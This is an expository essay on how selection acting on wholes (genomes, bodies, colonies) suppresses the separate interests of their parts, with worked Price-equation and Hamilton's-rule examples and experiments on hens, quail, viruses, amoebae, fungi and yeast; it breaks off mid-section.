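# When selection on a whole suppresses the separate interests of its parts

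## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Most living things consist of parts whose ancestors reproduced on their own. Genes that once copied themselves separately now sit together in genomes. The mitochondria that supply a cell's energy descend from free-living bacteria, and the cells of an animal descend from single-celled organisms. Ants, termites and some bees live in colonies where most members never breed. Evolutionary biologists study how such parts came to work for the larger unit, and why some of them still reproduce at its expense.

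The honeybee shows both. A full-sized hive holds one queen and 30,000 to 40,000 workers, all female. A worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Workers almost never lay while the colony has a queen. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, collected nearly 2,000 newly laid male eggs from four hives and traced them to queen or worker using an enzyme that often differs between the two. He then corrected for worker eggs that he could not tell from the queen's and for those that had disappeared before he reached them. He estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs, though anything from 4% to 14% would fit his data. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays eggs, or three or four per hive. About 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son, because other workers remove nearly all the eggs that workers lay.

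Tens of thousands of workers could lay eggs but do not, and only a handful do. One possible explanation is that laying harms the colony so much that even the layer does not benefit overall. Visscher thought this unlikely to be enough, since the harm to the colony is probably small compared with the benefit to a worker of having a son. The general question is when selection on a whole makes its parts serve it. A part is the lower-level unit (a gene, a cell, a worker), and a whole is the higher-level unit it belongs to (a genome, a body, a colony).

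### Selection at several levels at once

The question presupposes that natural selection can act on wholes and on parts alike. The usual grounds for thinking so come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

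- Variation: the units differ from one another.
- Differential reproduction: units of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

These conditions don't require organisms, or even DNA. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, as long as the correlation between parent and offspring holds.

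Molecules can meet the conditions. In test-tube experiments that Lewontin describes, RNA strands copied themselves with the help of an enzyme, and copying errors produced variants. When the experimenters added a substance that slows copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0. Cells meet the conditions too, as when a line of tumour cells divides faster than its neighbours and crowds them out. Groups are harder to picture as reproducing, but Lewontin gives the example of the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Over the following years it became milder, although mildness gave a virus particle no advantage over others in the same rabbit. Mosquitoes carry the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so a virus population that killed its rabbit quickly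 died with it, while milder populations spread to new hosts.

Selection can also act on a single gene at several of these levels. House mice carry a gene called *t*. In a male with one copy, about 85% of the effective sperm carry *t*, instead of the expected half. Biologists call this kind of bias meiotic drive. Males with two copies are sterile. Because one or two males dominate each small group, a group often ends up with only sterile males and dies out, along with its copies of *t*. Selection among sperm therefore raises the frequency of *t*, while selection among males and selection among groups lower it. Lewontin judged the three forces to be roughly equal in strength.

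The three conditions establish that selection can happen at a level, but not how strong it is there. A level of selection here means one at which units differ in reproductive success in a way that changes the next generation. Lewontin expected selection among groups to be weak in most species, because groups die out and produce new groups far more slowly than their members are born and die, and because a group passes on its character less faithfully than an organism does. Biologists use a formula called the Price equation to measure how much of a given change comes from each level.

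### Major transitions

A major transition is an evolutionary event in which units that reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) calls this condition mutual dependence, and also requires so little conflict inside the whole that it can be treated as a single individual. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, members of a colony depend on one another, but there is substantial conflict among them. Social aphids have little conflict, but mothers can still breed if their soldiers are taken away. Cellular slime moulds, which gather into a multicellular body only under harsh conditions, meet neither, and West and colleagues put humans in the same class.

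If a transition is defined by the absence of conflict, the definition already settles whether the whole suppresses its parts' separate interests. It seems cleaner to define the transition by mutual dependence and treat conflict as a separate matter of degree, because units can lose the ability to reproduce alone and still have conflicting interests in how the whole reproduces, as in *Melipona* bees.

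The biologist David Queller divided major transitions into fraternal ones, which join related parts, and egalitarian ones, which join unrelated parts. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the standard examples. Multicellular bodies and insect colonies arose by fraternal transitions, from cells or siblings that stayed together. The complex cell arose by an egalitarian transition, when one single-celled organism took in another from a different lineage, the ancestor of the mitochondrion. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that related parts need a life cycle through which the group can reproduce, while unrelated partners first need something to link their reproduction because kinship doesn't.

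### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

How strongly a family tie can align the interests of two units depends on their relatedness, written *r*, which measures how much more likely than chance they are to share a gene. It runs from 0 (no more likely than chance) to 1 (clones). A parent and its offspring have an *r* of 0.5, as do full siblings in most animals. In bees, a male carries a single set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter, so *r* is 0.75 between full sisters and 0.25 from a sister to her brother, which averages to 0.5.

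In 1964 W. D. Hamilton used relatedness to explain how selection could favour a unit that gives up reproduction of its own to help another. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *C* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the reproduction of the unit it helps, and *r* is the relatedness between them. For a daughter who either raises siblings or leaves to raise young of her own, Bourke writes the rule with both relatednesses showing: the number of extra siblings times her relatedness to siblings must exceed the number of offspring she gives up times her relatedness to offspring.

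Suppose that a young female could leave and raise four offspring, or stay and add five siblings to her mother's brood. If her mother mated with only one male, the siblings are full siblings, and selection favours staying, which is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 against 4 × 0.5 = 2 for leaving. If every extra sibling had a different father from hers, her relatedness to them would be 0.25. The same help would then be worth only 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and selection would favour staying only if she could add more than eight siblings.

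In a clone of cells, *r* is 1 for siblings and offspring alike, so the threshold is the same as for full siblings, and helping need only be slightly more productive than breeding. Bourke stresses, however, that the cells of a newly formed clone have no conflicting interests at all, whereas members of a family may share an interest in helping and still have conflicting interests over other things, such as who should replace a queen.

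### Conflict and "interest"

Biologists call differences of that kind conflict, meaning that two parts would each do best at a different value of some trait of the whole. A part does best when its inclusive fitness is highest. Inclusive fitness is the part's own reproductive success plus its effect on the success of its relatives. In the hive, the trait might be the share of males that are workers' sons. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a brother. The queen's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a worker's son, who is her grandson. Selection on workers therefore favors a larger share of workers' sons, while selection on the queen favors a smaller one.

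Some tensions inside a whole are trade-offs rather than conflicts in this sense. A body has to divide its resources between staying alive and making eggs or sperm. Bourke calls this a trade-off because genetically identical cells, whether ordinary or reproductive, all do best at the same division. A potential conflict may also never become an actual one. If a queen has mated with several males, each worker would do better to rear new queens from among her full sisters than from among her half-sisters, but the workers cannot tell which are which. Where parts have the means to act, West and colleagues expect selection to move each of them towards its own optimum, whatever the effect on the group. They therefore expect selection to maximise the group's reproduction only in the extreme case where no conflict remains within it.

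A part's "interest" is shorthand for what selection favours in it. Genes and cells have no motives, and the term applies to a worker bee whether or not it has any. Saying that *t* has an interest in entering more than half of a mouse's sperm means only that variants with this effect leave more copies than variants without it. "Cheat" and "selfish" can be translated in the same way. The translation is occasionally useful because the shorthand can wrongly suggest foresight. Selection among sperm continues to favour *t* even as whole groups become sterile and die out, whereas a planner in the position of *t* would hold back before its group became sterile.

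### Why the question needs care

A similar mistake about groups led to a long dispute. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards claimed that animal populations evolve to avoid overexploiting their resources, with members limiting their own breeding for the good of the group. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* says he knew that less prudent members might undermine this restraint from within. Lewontin compares the situation to a bank that is short of funds: each depositor gains by withdrawing early, but if all do, the bank fails and everyone loses. George C. Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that many supposed group adaptations follow from ordinary selection on individuals, that others, such as alarm calls, follow from help to relatives, and that nobody had good evidence of populations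 holding their numbers at an optimum. Most biologists sided with Williams. Lewontin largely did too, but he accepted the mouse gene and the myxoma virus as two well-documented cases of selection among groups. Later defenders of group selection, such as Wilson and Wilson, restated it without assuming that the group's interest prevails: selfish individuals may outcompete altruists within a group while groups of altruists outcompete selfish groups. *The Evolution of Group Selection*, a review of a history of the dispute, cites recent analyses suggesting that the rival approaches' mathematical models are equivalent. If so, much of the dispute was over how to account for the same selection, but Williams's objection to Wynne-Edwards still holds. A trait's benefit to the whole is not evidence that selection on the whole produced it, or that selection on the parts will preserve it.

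Judging a particular case therefore takes several steps, and the order matters, because an early answer can make later steps unnecessary.

1. Measure how strongly selection acts on the wholes and on the parts within them.
2. Check whether the parts' interests coincide. If they do so completely, there is nothing to suppress.
3. If they diverge, check for policing, meaning action by some parts that stops others from gaining reproduction at the group's expense.
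4. Check for new conflict during the whole's lifetime. A body that began as one cell acquires mutant cells as it grows.
5. Look for parts that bias their own transmission to the next generation, as *t* does.
6. Estimate whether the other parts will suppress such a cheat, which depends on what it costs them and on whether they have any means of stopping it.
7. Decide, from the conflict that remains, whether the whole counts as one agent.

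Rainey asks a version of the question about composites of humans and AI. The question also applies to AI systems made of parts, where training or copying takes the place of reproduction.

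## Measuring how strongly selection acts on parts and on wholes

Altruists spread only if the gains of altruistic groups over selfish ones outweigh the altruists' losses within each group. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that can express both effects on the same scale, and in 1972 he extended it to groups. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to that extension and to Hamilton's development of it.

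### The Price equation for two levels

The equation uses covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. To find the covariance of a trait and fitness, take each unit's deviation from the average trait, multiply it by the unit's deviation from average fitness, and average the products. The covariance is positive if units with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

Suppose that a population consists of groups of equal size. Let *Z* be the average trait in a group, *W* the average number of offspring per member, and Δ*Z* the difference between the average trait of the group's offspring and that of the group itself. Let *z̄* and *w̄* be the averages of the trait and of fitness over the whole population. Groups with a high *W* supply more of the next generation, so the average trait among all offspring is E[*W*(*Z* + Δ*Z*)] / *w̄*, where E means the average over groups. Subtracting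 the old average *z̄* and multiplying through by *w̄* gives

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = [E(*WZ*) − *w̄z̄*] + E(*W*Δ*Z*).

The part in brackets is the covariance of *W* and *Z*, so

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(*W*Δ*Z*).

The same reasoning works inside a single group, with members in place of groups. If offspring have exactly the trait of their parents, then *W*Δ*Z* for a group equals the covariance between its members' traits and their fitness. Writing *z* and *w* for a member's own trait and fitness, the equation becomes

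*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group].

Mean fitness times the change in the average trait equals the covariance of fitness and the trait between groups plus their average covariance within groups. If mutation or biased inheritance makes offspring differ from their parents, the equation includes another term for that difference. The expansion can be repeated for parts of parts, such as genes within cells within bodies.

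### A worked example

In a simple example, one group of ten animals has eight cooperators and another group of ten has two. A non-cooperator has 2 + 5*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its group. A cooperator in the same group has one fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
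| Offspring per non-cooperator | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Total offspring | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 40 (77%) | 4 (14%) | 44 (55%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 80% to 77% and from 20% to 14%, but rises overall from 50% to 55%. Most cooperators live in the more productive group, so they average more offspring than non-cooperators, even though a non-cooperator always does better than a cooperator in the same group.

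The two terms of the equation give the size of each effect. The groups average 5.2 and 2.8 offspring per member, 1.2 above and below the mean fitness of 4, and their shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the mean of 0.5. The between-group covariance is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within each group, cooperators have one fewer offspring than non-cooperators, so the covariance is −1 times the variance of the trait. That variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 in both groups, so the within-group term is −0.16. The two terms sum to 0.20, and dividing by mean fitness gives the rise of 0.05.

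### Hamilton's rule from the same numbers

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A cooperator gives up one offspring, so *C* = 1. Its presence raises *p* by a tenth, which adds half an offspring to each of the ten members, so *B* = 5. Relatedness depends on how much likelier a cooperator is than a non-cooperator to live among cooperators. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average non-cooperator in one with 32%, so *r* = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Then

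*rB* − *C* = 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8,

which is positive, so selection favours cooperating. Multiplying 0.8 by the total variance of the trait, 0.25, gives 0.20 again.

This calculation counts the cooperator among the animals it helps. If we count only the other nine, the net cost falls to 0.5, the benefit to them is 4.5, and the cooperator's relatedness to them is about 0.29, but *rB* − *C* is still 0.8.

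The value of *r* is also the share of the total variance that lies between groups, here 0.09 out of 0.25. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, uses this to show why kin selection and multilevel selection are equivalent. Selection among groups gets a weight of *r* and selection within groups a weight of 1 − *r*, so a rise in relatedness and a shift of variance from within groups to between them are the same change. Keeping the payoffs and the overall share of cooperators fixed and changing only how they are distributed shows how much this matters:

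| Cooperators in the two groups | *r* | Between-group term | Within-group term | Share of cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.55 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.44 |

Cooperators gain if *r* is above *C*/*B*, which is 0.2. When groups have either ten cooperators or none, there is no variation within them for selection to act on. The same is true of a body that grows from a single cell, until mutations arise.

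These figures describe one generation. If the two groups stayed apart, the share of cooperators would keep falling in both until none were left. If the offspring mixed and formed new groups of ten at random, the expected *r* would be only 0.1, and cooperators would decline on average. Cooperators can keep gaining only if something keeps making groups differ from one another, and grouping by family is an obvious candidate.

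### What the 2010 dispute was about

Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson criticized the kin-selection side of this equivalence in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), a paper on how colonies with non-breeding workers arise. They argued that inclusive fitness calculations work only under restrictive assumptions, for example that individuals' effects on fitness add up. They thought it better to model the population's births and deaths directly, and considered high relatedness more a consequence of colony life than its cause. Patrick Abbot and more than 130 other biologists replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness theory needs no such restrictions. They also pointed to its correct predictions, including some about sex ratios and conflict inside insect colonies.

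Part of the disagreement is about what *B* and *C* mean. Suppose that the benefit in the example were 5*p*² instead of 5*p*, so that cooperators accomplish more together. One can still estimate *B* by comparing groups, but the estimate depends on the population. It is 7 when the two groups hold ten and four cooperators, and 3 when they hold six and none, although *r* is 0.43 in both cases. Hamilton's rule correctly gives the direction of change each time, but only because *B* differs between the two populations. So the critics seem right that the rule can hold without additive effects. But a *B* estimated this way can't predict what will happen in a differently composed population, which supports Nowak and his co-authors.

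In a later book, Nowak and Roger Highfield made a similar complaint about the Price equation itself, calling it the equivalent of a mathematical tautology that can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank replies that he had used the phrase "mathematical tautology" earlier to mean two equivalent ways of writing the same thing, and that much of mathematics makes progress this way. He agrees that the equation alone can't follow a population through many generations, but adds that any other method given the same assumptions would have the same limit. This limit matters little for measuring selection that has already happened, but predicting whether a whole will go on suppressing its parts requires a model of how groups form and what their members do to one another.

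### What weakens selection among groups

High relatedness is not enough to suppress competition within groups if the groups cannot turn cooperation into extra offspring. In a simple model from Frank's 2011 article, each individual competes with its neighbours at some intensity between 0 and 1. Individuals that compete harder get a larger share of the group's output, but the output falls as average intensity rises. Selection within groups and selection among groups balance at an intensity of 1 − *r*, where *r* is relatedness, so groups with *r* = 0.5 settle at 0.5. If space or food largely fixes what a group can produce, restraint raises its output less. When competition has a tenth as strong an effect on output, the same groups settle at about 0.91, close to the level of 1 expected of unrelated individuals.

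The strength of selection also depends on speed, as Lewontin argued when he pointed to the slow turnover of groups. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes a simulation of primitive cells in which some genetic elements help their cell and others only use up its resources. If the elements copy themselves many times per cell division, the useless ones spread, the cells run out of resources, and cells with no genetic elements take over. If they copy themselves once per division, cells with elements outcompete those without, and the surviving cells carry only helpful elements. This result also depends on dividing cells distributing their elements at random, which leaves some daughter cells with only helpful elements. Selection among cells can then favour those daughter cells.

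### What counts as a group's fitness

In the worked example, a group's fitness was the number of offspring its members had. Fitness can also be the number of new groups that a group founds. The first is called multilevel selection 1 and the second multilevel selection 2. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished the two in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha developed the distinction in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006).

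The two counts can give different answers. Suppose there is room for only two groups, and the groups with 52 and 28 offspring each found one new group of ten with the same mix of types as their own offspring. The more cooperative group had almost twice as many births, but both groups produced one daughter group, and the share of cooperators falls from 0.50 to about 0.46.

Sometimes selection among groups can be measured only by counting the groups, not the individuals in them. Frank gives an example from Leigh Van Valen's work on mammals. Genera of large animals last longer, but genera of small animals produce new genera faster, and on balance the small-bodied genera multiply more. Within genera, however, body size tends to increase.

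Okasha suggests that the relevant sense of group fitness changes during a major transition. At first, groups matter because they affect how many offspring their members have. Groups reproduce as units only later. A honeybee colony is at the later stage. It grows by rearing workers and reproduces by sending out swarms and males, so measuring its fitness by the number of workers would be like measuring an animal's fitness by its weight. Researchers should therefore decide which count they mean before comparing the levels, and should not add daughter groups to members' offspring as though the units were the same.

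### Group differences that are only by-products

The between-group term can be positive even when belonging to a group has no effect on anyone's success. Suppose that fast animals have five offspring and slow ones three, whichever group they are in. If one group of ten has eight fast animals and another group of ten has two, the groups average 4.6 and 3.4 offspring per member, and the between-group term is 0.18. The averages differ only because the first group has more fast animals, and moving an animal to the other group would not change how many offspring it has. Frank points out that the arithmetic works for any grouping, including groupings with no biological meaning, so one could get a positive term by sorting solitary animals into groups on paper.

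Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth brought into evolutionary biology, is meant to deal with this. It is a regression that estimates how fitness depends on an individual's own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group:

*w* = constant + *b*₁*z* + *b*₂*Z*.

For the fast and slow animals, *b*₁ is 2 and *b*₂ is 0, so the apparent group effect disappears. For the cooperators, *b*₁ is −1 and *b*₂ is 5. These are −*C* and *B* from Hamilton's rule, and they contribute −0.25 and +0.45 to the total of 0.20. *Multi-level selection in biology* (2013) extends the regression by separating group traits that are sums of members' contributions from those that exist only because there is a group.

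Contextual analysis also has a weakness, which Okasha discusses. If every group produces exactly forty offspring and cooperators get a smaller share of them, an animal of either type does better in a group with many cooperators, because it faces weaker competition there, so *b*₂ is positive. But no group outproduces any other, so the Price equation correctly gives a between-group term of zero. Okasha treats contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation. Frank thinks this makes little sense, since the regression is just a more detailed model of fitness that one can put into the equation. Frank seems right, and it is sensible to calculate both *b*₂ and the between-group term. One can safely infer selection on groups only if groups differ in output and an individual's success depends on which group it is in.

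Even then, a regression shows only an association. Cooperative groups might happen to live where there is more food. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing which groups breed.

### Breeding from whole cages of hens

Laying hens that share a cage may peck one another to death, so a farmer who breeds from the best individual layers may be choosing the worst cage-mates. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead selected or rejected whole families. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed each sire family (hens with the same father) together in a cage. For comparison, he kept an unselected line, with about as many breeders, in one-bird cages.

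Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. The unselected hens, which had no cage-mates to peck them, died at a rate of 9.1%. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, and Muir called this speed the most surprising finding.

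The comparison isn't perfect, because the unselected hens lived alone, so they don't show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) report in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that survival worsened in a line bred from the best individuals of the same base population, with extensive feather pecking and more deaths from cannibalism. Better conditions over the years would not easily explain why survival improved in one line and worsened in the other.

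Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how selecting for survival can reduce it. A hen's genes affect her own survival, and through her behaviour they also affect the survival of each cage-mate. In a cage of *n* hens, her total effect on the population's average is

*A*_D + (*n* − 1)*A*_S,

where *A*_D is her genetic effect on herself and *A*_S her genetic effect on each of the others. Choosing the individuals that survive best mostly favours a high *A*_D. If hens with a high *A*_D tend to have a strongly negative *A*_S, perhaps because they are aggressive, average survival can fall. Ellen and colleagues report the same kind of reversal in flour beetles, where selecting individuals for larger population size made the next generation's population smaller.

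Relatedness can prevent this reversal, because a bird caged with relatives is affected by behaviour it shares with them. Muir and colleagues tested this in Japanese quail, caging birds in groups of sixteen with either birds that had the same father or birds from other families. They bred from the birds with the best genetic estimates for weight at 43 days, counting any bird that died before weighing as zero. The same statistical method in effect selected on individuals when cage-mates were unrelated, but also gave weight to the group's performance when they were related. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in birds caged with kin and 0.13 grams in those caged with non-kin. Mortality was 6.6% with kin and 8.5% with non-kin.

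The tenfold difference is close to what theory would predict. For selection on individuals' own performance, Ellen and colleagues give a formula in which the response is proportional to

*r*·*V*_total + (1 − *r*)[*V*_D + (*n* − 1)·Cov(*A*_D, *A*_S)],

apart from a scaling factor that changes only modestly with *r*. *V*_total is the variance among birds in their total effect, and *V*_D is the variance in their effect on themselves. The quail estimates make *V*_total about 223 and the square bracket about 6.6. The expression is then 6.6 for unrelated birds and about 61 for half-siblings, roughly nine times as much. This is only a rough check, since the quail experiment selected on estimates that also used information from relatives.

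These experiments strongly demonstrate that groups can differ in heritable ways and respond quickly to selection, but they don't show how often this happens in nature. Muir selected or rejected whole cages, so a hen could not gain by outcompeting her cage-mates. In the wild, an aggressive hen could leave more offspring than her victims. The groups were also families, so describing the result as kin selection would be equally correct.

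### Detecting selection at two levels from family trees

Most populations do not allow such experiments, and fitness is often hard to measure directly. In 2024, Vinicius Bonetti Franceschi and Erik Volz proposed looking for signs of opposing selection in family trees, and applied the method to about 1.2 million coronavirus sequences from the United Kingdom. Viruses suit this method because a mutation may help a virus multiply inside a patient while making it less likely to reach the next one. Such a mutation should appear on the tree more often than expected by chance, since it keeps succeeding within patients, but the branches it starts should be smaller and die out sooner than usual.

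In *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025) tested an adapted version of the method on simulated epidemics, because nobody knows the right answer in advance with real viruses. They gave some mutations an advantage within patients and a disadvantage in transmission. They then ranked the resulting branches by size and lifespan against branches started by other mutations. At first the method raised many false alarms, but comparing only branches that began in the same month largely fixed this.

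In simulations with 200,000 people, the method detected the mutation's reduction in transmission in all five runs where the mutation's effects were twofold, but in only two of ten runs where they were 10% or 30%. With 1.2 million people, it detected the reduction in all five runs at 30% but still in none at 10%. Simulated vaccination and public health measures reduced the number of infections and made moderate effects harder to detect. With these measures, the method detected the reduction in only one of ten runs at 10% or 30%, even with 1.2 million people.

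A negative result from this method is therefore weak evidence that selection within groups is absent, especially in a small data set. Moreno and colleagues call even a positive result circumstantial, and suggest using it to choose mutations for follow-up experiments. The method also detects only mutations that help at the lower level and harm at the higher one, so it would miss a trait that selection favours at both.

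## Checking whether the parts' interests coincide

Competition within a group requires differences among its members. In the earlier example, when each group held either ten cooperators or none, the within-group term was zero, even though a lone non-cooperator would have done well among cooperators. Many organisms recreate this arrangement every generation by passing through a bottleneck, in which a single cell or a single pair founds each new whole.

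### Founding by one cell

Suppose one cell in ten is a cheat, a cheat leaves twice as many spores as a cooperator in the same group, and a group of only cheats leaves none. If the spores of all groups mix and thousands of them found each new group, the ratio of cheats to cooperators doubles each round. The share of cheats rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%.

If each spore instead founds a group by itself, 18% of the spores are cheats after the first round, as before. But each cheat grows into a group of only cheats, which leaves no spores, so the cheats disappear in the next round. The bottleneck separates cheats from the cooperators they exploit, without changing how any cell behaves, and selection among groups then removes them. A cheat that can form a working group on its own would survive the bottleneck, but it would no longer gain anything from cheating.

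A group that grows from one cell is a clone, apart from new mutations. A cell's relatedness is 1 both to its sister cells and to any offspring it could produce by leaving. These equal values cancel out in Hamilton's rule, so helping only has to be slightly more productive than breeding.

### Founding by one lifelong pair

Founding a family from a pair removes less variation than founding it from a single cell, because the pair's offspring are not identical. But it limits the family to the genes of two parents, and a daughter can pass on her genes equally well by raising full siblings or offspring of her own. If she carries one copy of a gene, half of her offspring will inherit it. If the gene is rare, about half of her full siblings also carry it, because they had the same chance of inheriting it from the same parent. In bees, a female's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her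 brothers, which averages to the same 0.5 if the colony raises both equally.

| How the group forms | Relatedness to those helped | Relatedness to own offspring | Extra relatives needed per offspring given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells stay with the cell that produced them | 1 | 1 | more than 1 |
| Cells from several clones gather, with an average *r* of 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | more than 1.25 |
| Daughters stay with a mother who has one mate for life | 0.5 | 0.5 | more than 1 |
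| Daughters stay with a mother who has two mates | 0.375 | 0.5 | more than 1.33 |

In *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, Boomsma (2009) concluded that under lifelong monogamy even a small benefit of helping can be enough for eusociality to evolve, if it lasts for the helpers' whole lives. The pairing has to be lifelong because a permanent worker cannot later leave to breed. If her mother took a new mate halfway through the season, the later brood would be her half-siblings, and a daughter who could still leave would do better than one who could not. Termite queens keep their original mate, and queens of ants, bees and wasps mate only at the start of adult life.

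It was long unclear whether helpers provide even a small benefit, since early studies suggested that wasps and bees raise fewer young per head in larger groups. Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, tested this in 20 nests of the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, each with one founding female. They removed none, about a quarter or about half of each nest's new workers until the colony began producing males and future queens. Twelve nests, four from each treatment, survived long enough to count.

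Output per worker did not depend on how many workers there were. But a colony's output of males and future queens rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters who stayed, because early workers raise more workers. In a model based on these data, when mothers mated only once, a gene for staying could spread even if helpers were no better at raising young than solitary females. When mothers had several mates, it spread only if productivity was unrealistically high. The sample was small, at twelve nests, and these wasps are only a stand-in for the first helpers because they have been social for some 50 million years.

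West and colleagues point out that the interests of unrelated partners, such as a host and the bacteria living inside it, can nearly coincide even though kinship cannot align them. This can happen if the host passes the bacteria only to its own offspring, since bacteria that help the host reproduce then multiply too. Relatedness among the bacteria also matters, because if one host contains several strains, a strain that helps less can live off the others' efforts. West and colleagues think clonal inheritance was probably important for mitochondria and for *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside aphids.

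### Removing the bottleneck in the laboratory

If bottlenecks protect cooperation, cooperation should decay without them. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is convenient for testing this because its groups form when separate cells gather. The amoebae live alone in soil until they starve, and then about 10,000 come together. About a fifth of them die to build a stalk, and the others climb it and turn into spores. Some clones cheat by supplying more than their share of the spores. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011) describes a possible mechanism, in which a less sticky cell slides to the back of the moving mass, where spores form, although a cell that is too slippery falls off.

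Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues grew 24 lines from a single clone. In each round, a million thoroughly mixed spores hatched, fed and formed fruiting bodies (stalks with their spores). A cell with a new cheating mutation therefore lived mostly among cells without it. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) report in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* that after 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. Slides from a talk by Strassmann put the number at 18. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies alone, with 69% in the worst line. Mixtures with more of these clones produced far fewer spores.

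The non-fruiting mutants might have spread for a reason unrelated to cheating, such as being better at catching bacteria. Walker and colleagues had reason to suspect this, because when they sequenced the lines they found 15 different mutations in one gene, *grlG*, which earlier work had linked to feeding. To test it, they evolved further lines in which the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage. Non-fruiting mutants hardly increased in these lines, so their advantage must have come mainly from the multicellular stage, most likely through cheating.

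A single-cell bottleneck would have stopped these mutants only if they arise rarely enough. Kuzdzal-Fick's team repeatedly restarted each of 90 lines from one randomly chosen amoeba, so that selection could remove only the most harmful mutations. After almost a thousand generations, every line could still form fruiting bodies. With no losses in roughly 90,000 chances, the rate of loss is probably below about 3 in 100,000 per generation. The team calculated that a colony founded by one cell could go through at least 100 generations before cheats became a problem. A hundred doublings would produce about 10³⁰ cells, far more than a blue whale has. But the calculation covers only one kind of cheat in one species, and mutations in large bodies do cause cancer.

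Wild amoebae fit this pattern. Their groups are mostly clonal, and researchers found no non-fruiting cheats among more than 2,000 wild clones.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, directly compared high and low relatedness using two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, one that could not fuse with other individuals and one that could. Cooperation remained high in the variant that could not fuse. It declined in every line of the other variant, and spore yield fell about threefold on average. The decline came from mutants that invested less in the shared body and did well only when fused with cooperators.

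Not every difference between high and low relatedness is due to cheating, though. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness in a social amoeba*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild clones of *Dictyostelium* and followed them for ten social generations. One clone took over all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three clones predominated at low relatedness, but cheating did not explain the difference. Relatedness experiments therefore need a direct test for cheating, such as mixing descendants with their ancestor.

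### Evolving new groups from single cells

Other researchers start with single cells and select for groups. In brewer's yeast, a daughter cell normally separates from its mother, but if a mutation disables the gene *ACE2*, the cells stay attached and form a branching cluster called a snowflake. The cluster grows until it breaks, probably from mechanical strain, according to *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity as a passenger phenotype*.

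Snowflake yeast did not have to evolve a way to keep its groups clonal, because the way its clusters break gave it a bottleneck from the start. Every cell in a broken-off branch descends from the cell at its base. If a mutation arises in one cell, the whole branch that grows from that cell carries it, and any piece that breaks off within that branch becomes a cluster of only mutants.

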